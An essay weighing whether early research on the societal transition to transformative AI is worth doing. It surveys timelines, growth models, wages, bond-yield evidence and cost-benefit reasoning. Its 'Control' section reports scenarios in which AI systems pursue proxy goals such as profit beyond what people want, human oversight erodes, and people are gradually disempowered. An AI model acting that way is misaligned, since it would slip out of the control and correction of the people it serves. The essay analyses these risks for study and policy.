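# Studying the transition to machine intelligence before it happens: is early research worth doing?

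## What the research studies and why its timing is disputed

Machine intelligence is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. The transition to it is the period when machines take over most of that work and society changes as a result. Since about 2014, a small number of researchers, mostly with backgrounds in philosophy, economics and computer science, have tried to work out how the transition might affect growth, jobs, political power and institutions, and what people could do beforehand to make it go better. They have no past case to observe, only rough analogies. Supporters think even a modest chance that the transition will come soon or suddenly justifies the effort. Critics reply that the work is premature, or that people closer to the event, perhaps with help from AI systems, will do it far better.

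### Soon and sudden

Many writers on the subject prefer the term transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is broader than machine intelligence because it would include a system that transformed scientific research but could not do most office jobs. Neither term has a precise boundary. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord compares artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly another name for machine intelligence) to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan sensibly for walking into the cloud even though nobody can identify the step at which they entered it.

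Timelines are estimates of when the transition will happen. Since nobody knows, a timeline should give probabilities across a range of years, because a single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Forecasters also misunderstand each other because they are dating different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it spreads into widely used products, and when change across society begins. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The economist's date is usually the relevant one for research on society, although very capable systems might shorten the gap by helping to deploy themselves.

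Takeoff speed is a separate quantity that measures how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it once the transition has begun. In an essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades.

A "fast" transition can mean one that starts soon or one that happens suddenly, and the case for early research relies on both. The transition could begin next year and take thirty years, or begin in 2070 and finish in a month. If it starts soon, researchers have fewer years to work beforehand, and if it happens suddenly, everyone else has less time to join them after noticing it.

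The second effect is on how many people will work on the problem later. In a slow takeoff, Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect concern about AI to spread until public support for safety work matches or exceeds support for work on climate change, and they suggest that total effort might grow by a factor of hundreds. Researchers would also know by then what kind of system they were dealing with. In a fast takeoff, most of those people would never join the effort, so existing work would matter much more. The essay is about the safety of AI systems, but its reasoning also applies fairly well to research on society.

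A "fast" transition can mean one that comes soon or one that happens suddenly, and confusing the two can mislead people about how urgent the research is. Someone who expects the transition to come soon but gradually should also expect many other people to help with the research, and so has less reason to hurry than the word "fast" suggests. If the transition is expected to be distant but sudden, there is good reason to want the research finished beforehand, but no particular reason to want it started this year.

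### Society as the subject

Technical safety research, often called alignment, aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. Research on societal impacts is mostly about what happens if the systems do what their owners want. It covers who those owners are, what happens to people who live on wages, and whether a government that no longer needs soldiers or clerks still needs the consent of its citizens.

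Lists of such questions overlap a good deal. *A survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI*, co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, sorts them into five areas: science, cooperation, power, epistemics (how people come to know things) and values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, covers more topics. An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse list ten challenges they expect from one, including takeover by AI, new destructive weapons, ways of concentrating power, the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space.

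AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, also asks how much advance notice of disruptive change people should expect, and whether anyone can say anything meaningful about how present choices affect long-term outcomes. If nobody can, the group loses much of its reason for asking its other questions.

This research overlaps with technical work. Daniel Dewey, in *Potential risks from advanced AI*, used the name "strategic risks" for dangers that come from how governments, companies and other powerful actors react to the prospect of advanced AI and choose to use it. Some of these dangers call for engineering, even though they are political. For example, Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition, worries that a small group could use AI to seize power, and one of its responses is to plan technical methods for auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. The distinction between strategic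 and technical work still matters for deciding where an extra researcher should go, because they have received very different amounts of attention. Forethought says most work to date has gone into the risk of misaligned AI, partly because early writers made the case for that area so well.

### Who has done the work

In August 2014, Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, published *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, an early outline of the subject. He predicted faster growth, falling wages and a future shaped by more than human values (Christiano 2014). That year he and Katja Grace, a researcher trained in philosophy and economics, started AI Impacts. According to AI Impacts, the project began as an experiment in comparing charitable causes through structured arguments. The founders turned to AI when they saw that many decisions, including their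 own, depended on considerations that people had done little to research or even write down.

AI Impacts describes research into the transition as "radically neglected". A research group has an interest in calling its own field neglected, but the group's early budget fits the description. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The grants paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

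Larger funding became a prospect through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky led and that is now called Coefficient Giving. An early review, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains that it looked into AI because the stakes were potentially high and few philanthropists seemed to be paying attention. Staff consulted Christiano in the spring of 2015. According to the notes, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015), he thought that speeding up AI might leave society less prepared for the transition, but opposing considerations left him highly uncertain about the overall effect. A year later Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority. In the accompanying argument, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*,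 he acknowledged that this was a gamble. He saw "much room for debate" in ranking the cause so high and thought that a funder in Open Philanthropy's position ought to take such risks.

Some of the institutions that studied these questions have closed or shrunk, but the research continues. The Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy's team for big-picture questions of this kind no longer exist. AI Impacts once had three regular staff and now lists one researcher, Grace. Forethought presents itself as carrying on the tradition. It published more than 20 papers in its first year, and its newsletter now covers topics as varied as a possible international project to build AGI and designs for AI tools that would help groups of people reason together.

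### The case in five premises

Stated as an argument, the case for early research goes like this. Each premise has an obvious place to push.

1. The transition would matter greatly. AI might, however, spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did, and then institutions would have decades to adjust without anybody's forecasts.
2. It might come soon or suddenly. Magnus Vinding, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, doubts that this possibility should steer the work, because gradual scenarios may have stakes just as high and a better chance of success.
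3. Research can improve how it goes. The trouble is what Ord calls nearsightedness: work aimed at a distant problem whose shape is unclear may turn out to have been about some other problem.
4. Few people are doing it. That was plainly true in 2015, but the neighbouring field of AI governance, which studies how to steer AI through laws and institutions, now has hundreds of practitioners by Ord's count.
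5. Those who come later cannot fully make up for its absence. *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay of 2026, replies that AI will at some point multiply the capacity for this sort of research, so that much of what people add today could become orders of magnitude less valuable.

A person could accept that the transition matters, that research helps and that few people do any, and still think the research should wait. The case for starting now depends on the claim about latecomers. The chance that the transition comes soon or suddenly matters mainly because latecomers would then have less time to work, which supports that claim.

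Research on AI's effects on society may still be scarce, even though neighbouring fields have grown. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop after it reaches general human ability, describes the effects of such systems on economics, politics, education and psychology as "currently poorly understood" and calls for more effort to map them. This is some evidence that the gap has persisted despite the boom in AI. It is weaker evidence that one more researcher could close much of the gap, since these effects may be hard to study.

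AI researchers have in the past been unconvinced about the timing. In a survey discussed on the blog Slate Star Codex, they rated how valuable it was to work on the risk of hostile AI at that time, compared with other problems in their field. 22% answered "much less valuable", 41% "less valuable", 28% as valuable, and about 8% more valuable. The blog's charitable reading was that researchers found the danger plausible but saw little point in working on it yet. The question was about technical risk, so it bears on social research only by analogy, and people who build AI have no special expertise in how long institutions take to prepare.

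People no longer need to think the transition is far away to be sceptical of early work. Some of those most convinced that it is coming have reasons to save some money for later. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why spending charitable money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion could be valuable. If a dollar buys far more research at that point, donors have a reason to keep some of their money until then.

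### What one extra year of work is worth

Arguments about starting early use the concepts of expected value and marginal value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Marginal value is the expected benefit of one more unit of work, given what others will do anyway. It usually falls as a field grows, because people tend to work on the easiest and most important questions first. Economists call this diminishing returns.

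Suppose that one extra researcher-year is worth 100 points divided by the number of researcher-years that everyone else will put in before the results are needed. (A comment under *Which questions can't we punt* uses a rule of this shape and notes that it is a common assumption.) Suppose there is a 10% chance of a sudden transition, in which the others manage only 10 researcher-years, and a 90% chance of a gradual one, in which they manage 1,000. The extra year is then worth 10 points in the sudden case and 0.1 points in the gradual case. Its expected value is

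0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 points,

and the unlikely case supplies 1 of those 1.09 points. This is the pattern behind the claim that a modest chance can justify work now.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the chance of a sudden transition is cut to 1%, the extra year is worth about 0.2 points, half from each case. If few other researchers join in the gradual case either, so that the others contribute only 10 researcher-years in both cases, the extra year is worth 10 points in both, and the chance of a sudden transition no longer matters. If only one early project in five is relevant to the transition that arrives, every figure falls to a fifth. So the disagreement is partly about probabilities, but at least as much about how many other people will work on the problem and how well anyone can choose early projects that will prove relevant.

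### What counts as early

In 2014, "early" meant decades ahead. Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, and a long one meant no sign of AGI within 30. By 2026 the view that AI will be transformative had become "pretty mainstream", according to Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?*. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord kept to a median of 2038 for transformative AI but could not rule it out within nine months. *Which questions can't we punt* defines the early period by research capacity rather than dates. The period ends shortly after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level, which the paper guesses will take about five years, or anywhere from 1.5 to 15. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to go from a plan to real influence. That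 delay was no great obstacle in 2014, but by 2026 he put the chance that a new book would arrive too late at one in five.

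## What the transition might do to society

The case for early research starts from the premise that the transition would matter greatly. Christiano's 2014 outline is still a useful introduction to that premise because it names only three effects and says how confident he was in each. He gave human-level AI a better than one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime. If it did, he thought much faster growth and falling human wages were both fairly likely, and that regulators would probably fail to prevent them. He expected these changes to leave people better off on balance. He considered the third effect, a future shaped partly by goals that no human holds, more speculative, probably bad, and easier to prevent through coordination. He also thought it mattered most in the long run. He did not expect any of the three to come in a single jump.

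### Growth

An economy today gains workers only as fast as people have and raise children, but anyone with enough chips can copy a program. Once machines do most of the work, the workforce can grow as fast as factories make chips and robots. Christiano expected this to speed up economic growth even if technology did not improve. Machines that do research can speed up growth further by finding ways to make machines cheaper.

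Christiano gave the crudest version of the usual story about research. Suppose a year of work halves the cost of a given amount of AI labour. The same budget now buys twice as much research, so the next halving takes six months and the one after that takes three. The halvings after the first take 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 year in total, so the cost reaches zero a year after the first halving. Christiano said that nothing real behaves like this. The most obvious omission is that discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out.

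To allow for that, suppose each halving needs r times as much research as the one before. Each halving then takes r/2 times as long as the last. With r = 1.5, the halvings take 12 months, 9 months, a little under 7 months and so on, and the process still runs away, but after four years instead of two. With r = 2, each halving takes a year, so progress is fast but steady. With r = 3, each halving takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows down even though machines are doing all the research. Much of the debate over explosive growth is about whether r is below 2 and how long it would stay there. Christiano thought diminishing returns would outweigh the speedup only at a level far beyond human ability. He called that "a pretty solid prediction" but left the argument for another occasion.

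His other evidence was historical. By his figures, the world economy took more than 1,500 years to double around 10,000 years ago (annual growth of roughly 0.05%), about 150 years in the seventeenth century (0.5%) and about 15 years in the twentieth (5%). Another tenfold speedup would mean a doubling every 18 months, or growth of nearly 60% a year. But growth stopped accelerating some decades ago, and Christiano did not think anyone should extrapolate the trend with confidence. He concluded only that a future with much faster growth should not surprise people. That seems fair, because three data points, the earliest from long before anyone kept accounts, cannot support much more.

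Economists who doubt a tenfold speed-up usually point to bottlenecks. If machines make nine of a job's ten equally long steps instantaneous, the job goes only ten times faster, because somebody still has to do the tenth. If they make five steps instantaneous, it goes twice as fast. Reorganising firms adds further delay. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that a technology like AI can require large investments in organisation before measured productivity rises, and that official statistics at first miss these investments. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the growth models and calls the paths they predict "radically assumption-sensitive".

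*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can in principle do all work with a finite amount of computation. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy and logistics. He calls work supplementary if the economy can grow without more of it, and suggests crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics as examples. As computing power becomes abundant, firms eventually automate every bottleneck, because leaving one to a fixed number of humans would hold back the rest of the economy. In this model, bottlenecks delay fast growth but do not prevent it.

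The model also gives a speed. With AI doing science as well as production, output eventually grows at the rate

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β),

where g_Q is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing power grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30% a year. That is roughly ten times the present rate, yet growth stays at 30% and never explodes, since an explosion would need computing power itself to explode. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, however, while Christiano's argument is largely that machines would be building the machines. If AI can run chip factories and power stations, g_Q may rise as the economy grows, and the reassuring result no longer follows. A great deal then depends on how fast an automated industry could reproduce itself, which is a question about mines and factories as much as about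 software.

### Wages

Christiano argued that past automation, which left people in work, is decent evidence about the near future but poor evidence about the distant one. His example was horses and carriages, which made each other more useful until engines replaced the horses. He expected pay to fall for many kinds of worker and rise for those whose skills still complemented the machines, a group that would eventually shrink to nobody.

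Wages rise at first because employers compete for people who can do the parts of a process that machines can't. When machines do the rest cheaply, more output depends on those parts. The wage premium disappears once machines can do them too. In Restrepo's model, a person's wage then settles at or below the cost of the computation needed to replicate the most demanding work they do. If an hour of a surgeon's hardest work takes $200 of computing, a hospital has no reason to pay the surgeon $250. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the computing cost of replicating it, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

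Labour's share of national income therefore falls towards zero as computing power grows. It is unclear how soon this would happen. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the computers in the economy. The second figure comes from work by AI Impacts on capacity in early 2023. On these estimates, the computers together matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even at the lower estimate for a brain, capacity would have to rise about 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. AI may need far less computation than a brain to do a job, or it may need more, so the comparison shows little beyond how large the uncertainty is.

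Christiano expected wages to be very low in absolute terms, but Restrepo's model implies that total wages never fall below their level before AI. He reasons that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so if an efficient economy employs them elsewhere, they must be worth at least as much there. Restrepo acknowledges that this holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and its inhabitants would have to outbid the owners of machines for both. A horse in 1950 could pull a cart as well as ever, but its work no longer covered the cost of its pasture. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy enough to limit the damage, and he may be right, but his model does not guarantee it.

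Workers do better in his model when AI does science too. Wages rise with the stock of knowledge, which in the example above means 10% a year while output grows 30%. People would earn steadily more from their work, but their share of total output would shrink toward zero. Other models produce different results, and Korinek and Suh's scenarios for the transition include wages that rise, stagnate or collapse.

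The order of events may matter more to people working at the time than the end point. If a shortage of computing power limits the pace of automation, firms automate tasks gradually, wages change smoothly and total wages rise. If computing power is plentiful and the pace depends on better algorithms, a whole category of work can be automated at once. Pay in that category may drop overnight, while people whose tasks machines still can't do earn large temporary premiums.

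In February 2026, a Citrini essay describing a darker scenario went viral, and share prices fell at around the same time. The essay, written as if looking back from June 2028, describes companies replacing office workers with AI, the workers ceasing to spend, and the companies responding to weak demand by automating further. Interviewed in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin was unconvinced, because the income from all that output has to go to someone, and someone has to buy what firms produce. His objection is to the spiral of falling demand, but abrupt job losses could happen without one.

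Total employment is a poor test of which kind of transition is happening, because total wages rise through most of Restrepo's gradual transition. Pay by occupation would be more informative. If pay fell suddenly for work that AI had just become able to do, while rising for neighbouring work, that would suggest an abrupt transition.

### Control

Most of the processes that will shape the next fifty years have no aim. Human desires are the main exception, and Christiano took this as a reason for optimism because, if people survive, the future should end up roughly as they want it. AI could add other forces that push steadily in a direction of their own.

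Christiano used PepsiCo as an example. It would be surprising today if the company controlled 30% of the world's resources and used them for a corporate mission that interested nobody, because PepsiCo is a group of people legally obliged to act in other people's interest. If AI systems did the managing, investing and designing, they could go on maximising profit long after profit had stopped being a good proxy for anything people want, without anyone having seized power. Human oversight would also weaken. If seven billion people supervised the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers, each person would be responsible for a thousand. At 70 trillion, each would be responsible for ten thousand, most of them more capable than their supervisor. Christiano doubted that people would resist much, because most do not care greatly who holds resources in the far future, and machines might make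 a plausible case for equal moral standing.

Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that existing trends and incentives could erode human influence over society's main systems to the point of existential catastrophe, even without a hostile AI or a single transformative advance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of one route, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose jobs that can support them, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped work today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI nobody would miss them. A general strike would then threaten no one, and people would have to rely on legal rights for protection that they now get partly from being needed.

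*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critical reply, points out that these scenarios all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because advanced AI needs chip plants, electricity grids, enforceable contracts and paying customers, and a society in which most people cannot afford food might not keep those going. Breakdown could slow the process and give people time to react, though it would itself be harmful.

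David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin, was more hopeful, replying that mass unemployment would lead to political movements and government cheques. That is plausible in democracies where voters can see what is happening to them. It is less plausible if people lose influence through thousands of small decisions to delegate to machines, each of which saves money and is too minor to provoke protest. Cheques would also keep people fed without restoring their influence. Christiano thought regulation was more likely to succeed here than with growth or wages, because keeping enterprises under human direction would cost much less than giving up automation.

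This scenario does not support early research well, because it would unfold slowly. Many more people would have time to notice the problem and study it, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect of slow takeoffs in general. Early work would still have an advantage if the first steps were hard to reverse.

### The test from interest rates

One of Christiano's readers objected that if the economy is going to grow explosively within a few decades, investors should have some idea of it, and 30-year government bonds should have paid far more interest than they did. Economists have since taken up this objection seriously.

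Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turned this into a way of forecasting AI. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. Either way people lend less and borrowers have to offer more. Share prices are harder to read, because extinction would push them down while growth might push them up. With a term for extinction, the textbook relation known as the Ramsey rule is

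r = ρ + γg + δ,

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would lift it to 31%, and a 5% yearly risk of extinction with ordinary growth would lift it to 8%.

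Real interest rates have tended to follow growth. Chow and colleagues found this pattern in inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and again in real rates built from inflation forecasts for 89 countries. None of those economies was growing at close to 30% a year, so applying the pattern to transformative AI is a long extrapolation. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues had concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly wrong.

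Christiano accepted the second option. He agreed that investors gave little weight to an AI boom, but thought 30-year bond prices just reflected conventional opinion about growth, since traders get almost no feedback on such forecasts and a bet against them ties up money for decades. For him, saying that the market had mispriced AI only meant that his view was unpopular. He had made a small bet against 30-year US debt himself. A reader objected that most of the stock market's value also lies in distant cash flows, so if the market could not price those, it could not price anything. Christiano answered that he trusted the prices of companies relative to one another more than the overall level. This distinction is reasonable, because someone who misjudges how a company will do next year finds out within a year.

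Real rates have risen since then. Halperin put the 30-year US rate at 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in over 20 years but still within historical norms. In August it was about 3%, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The ten-year rate was 2.91% on December 2 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Halperin thinks such rates rule out a confident expectation of 30% growth soon, but he does not think anyone could tell from them whether growth will be 5% rather than 2% or 3%.

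Bond yields are also poor evidence about small probabilities, which the case for early research relies on. Suppose investors see a chance p that a bond will be worthless to them within h years, because everyone will either be dead or have all they could want. The bond's price falls by the fraction p, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/h. A 20% chance within 30 years would add only 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year rate. A 20% chance within ten years would add 2.2 points to the ten-year rate, leaving about 0.7% for everything else, which looks too low in a year of heavy borrowing. A 5% chance within ten years would add half a point, which nobody could distinguish from the other influences on bonds.

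The analysts whom Robertson quotes blame large bond sales by AI companies as well as government deficits. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for 2025. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that deficits matter more, because long-term yields barely changed when AI shares fell sharply in early November. A Reuters columnist suggests instead that bond markets may at last be adjusting to AI investment and its economic effects.

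Studies of AI news complicate the picture further, because interest rates have tended to fall around it rather than rise as expected. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) covers 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed down for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI sooner. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the rise of about one percentage point since 2020 in the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. The paper's estimates of the natural rate fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around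 the AI news dates. Budget news explained about a fifth of the rise, and most of it remains unexplained.

The simplest interpretation is that investors took each release as a sign of slower growth or of a smaller chance of some extreme outcome. Kung, Lustig and Paron offer another in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggesting that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and so makes its debt safer. Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), built a model in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate drops almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen because gains from AI go mainly to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. If Maresca is right, low rates are not evidence against a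 boom of that size, though they are still some evidence against 30% growth that most people expect to share in.

### Questions that bear on a decision

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, proposes nine "Grand Challenges", from economic growth and income distribution to information flows and human well-being. Broad lists like this one and MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten challenges of an intelligence explosion are good for dividing up a field, but less useful for finding questions whose answers would change what somebody does.

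Central bankers already have to judge how AI will affect growth. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to push up the natural rate of interest and has raised his estimate slightly. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold inflation down, which would allow lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch describe both positions. This dispute is about fairly ordinary changes in growth, and central banks employ many economists to study it. The possibility of 30% growth gets less attention, partly because no official has to act on it soon.

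Legislatures also face a slower decision about how to distribute income. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Halperin is surprised that economists have studied the best redistribution policy so little. Legislatures may need to act early, because new claims on computing power are easier to create before owners have organised to defend the old ones. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano (2014) thought there was a good chance that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives would have very long-lasting consequences. Whether he was right matters more to a tax committee today than the exact point at which labour's share of income reaches zero.

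Questions of control come up whenever a company or ministry hands a task to an AI system. Acemoglu and Lensman showed that if society cannot undo the adoption of a potentially disastrous technology, it should adopt it gradually and watch what happens. A regulator can use that result only if someone can tell beforehand which uses are hard to undo. Letting an AI system own a company might be hard to undo, but using one to keep the company's accounts probably would not be.

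## How a modest probability can justify work now

Anyone who pays for research on the transition gives up something else the money could have done. The research is worthwhile if

probability of the scenario × improvement the work brings × value at stake > the good the same money would do elsewhere.

The improvement is how much the work raises the chance of a good outcome, or lowers the chance of a bad one, if the scenario happens. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. Most public argument is about the probability, but people usually know least about the improvement.

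### A programme costing $100 million

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a scenario that puts the lives of all 8 billion people now alive at risk. Suppose also that a $100 million programme would lower the chance of their deaths in that scenario by one in a million. Leaving future generations out, the expected number of lives saved is

0.1 × 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,

at a cost of $125,000 each.

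Whether that is good value depends on who is paying. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that US agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more when they set safety rules. At $10 million a life, the programme is worth 80 times its cost. But a donor who knows of a charity that saves a life for $5,000 could save 20,000 lives with the same money. To match the charity, the programme would have to lower the risk by 2.5 in 100,000, 25 times the assumed figure. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's 2025 post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten) similarly compares Jones's $10 million with what the best charities achieve.

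Uncertainty about how much the research would help weakens the case for the programme more than the 10% probability does. Even if the scenario were certain, each life saved would cost $12,500, two and a half times the charity's price. Informed estimates of the probability also tend to lie within a factor of ten of one another, but the improvement from the research could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. The research could also make things worse, and there is no past transition to check against.

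Most research on wages or political power does not aim to prevent deaths, but the same condition applies to it. Suppose a transition with a 10% chance of happening would call for a new way of sharing income, and that a well-designed scheme would be worth 1% of American GDP, which Stanford's business school puts at more than $310 billion (Stanford GSB, 2026). If a $1 million study raises the chance of such a scheme by one in a thousand, its expected benefit is about $31 million, though the one in a thousand is again the least reliable number. A finance ministry should be pleased with that return. At $10 million a life, however, the benefit is equivalent to saving about three lives, and the charity would have saved 200 with the same $1 million.

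### Forecasts from 2016 to late 2026

In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. His evidence was thin. He suspected that experts answered surveys off the cuff, and he thought trends in computing power revealed little about when AI would match people. He relied more on long conversations with three friends who were fairly junior researchers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, but he warned that the three were not a representative sample.

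Karnofsky argued in Coefficient Giving's companion essay that the stakes were more than high enough to justify work with a one-in-ten chance of being relevant. He thought a foundation should treat twenty years as urgent because new fields and institutions take about that long to grow. His biggest reservation had always been whether acting early would help, since work on a technology so distant and so poorly understood "could easily be futile". He became more hopeful after learning of technical problems that researchers could already work on.

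His argument gives less support to research on society. He was mainly concerned with misuse and accidents. He was less inclined to fund work on job losses because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

Ten years later, a 10% chance within 20 years looks low. In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Ord gives a median of 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He also reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2030. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050.

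The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a broader group, surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

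The same experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would have an impact at least as large as agriculture's by 2040. This is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, possibly because some experts expect AI to transform society without meeting the panel's demanding definition of AGI. A few very high forecasts would also raise an average more than a median.

In November 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI systems good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given the first milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029, and his forecast was the earliest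 in the group. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why a mere doubling alarmed forecasters. Progress comes from larger computers as well as better methods, so for AI to double the overall pace through methods alone, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' labour. If the two matter equally and the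 computers available for experiments grow only at their old pace, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's rough estimate is that labour must rise tenfold.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report also covers only one company. Forecasts that move by a year or more within three months may also move back.

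Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Research on society depends more on those effects than on mathematics.

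All of these forecasts put the chance of the transition within 20 years well above 10%. But even if the probability in the worked example rises from 10% to 50%, which cuts the cost per life from $125,000 to $25,000, the charity is still five times better value.

### How much a government should spend

Jones asks how much a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, assuming that somebody will develop it anyway. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that period a one-off risk either kills everyone or passes. If the person spends x on safety, the risk is

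δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and future generations count for nothing.

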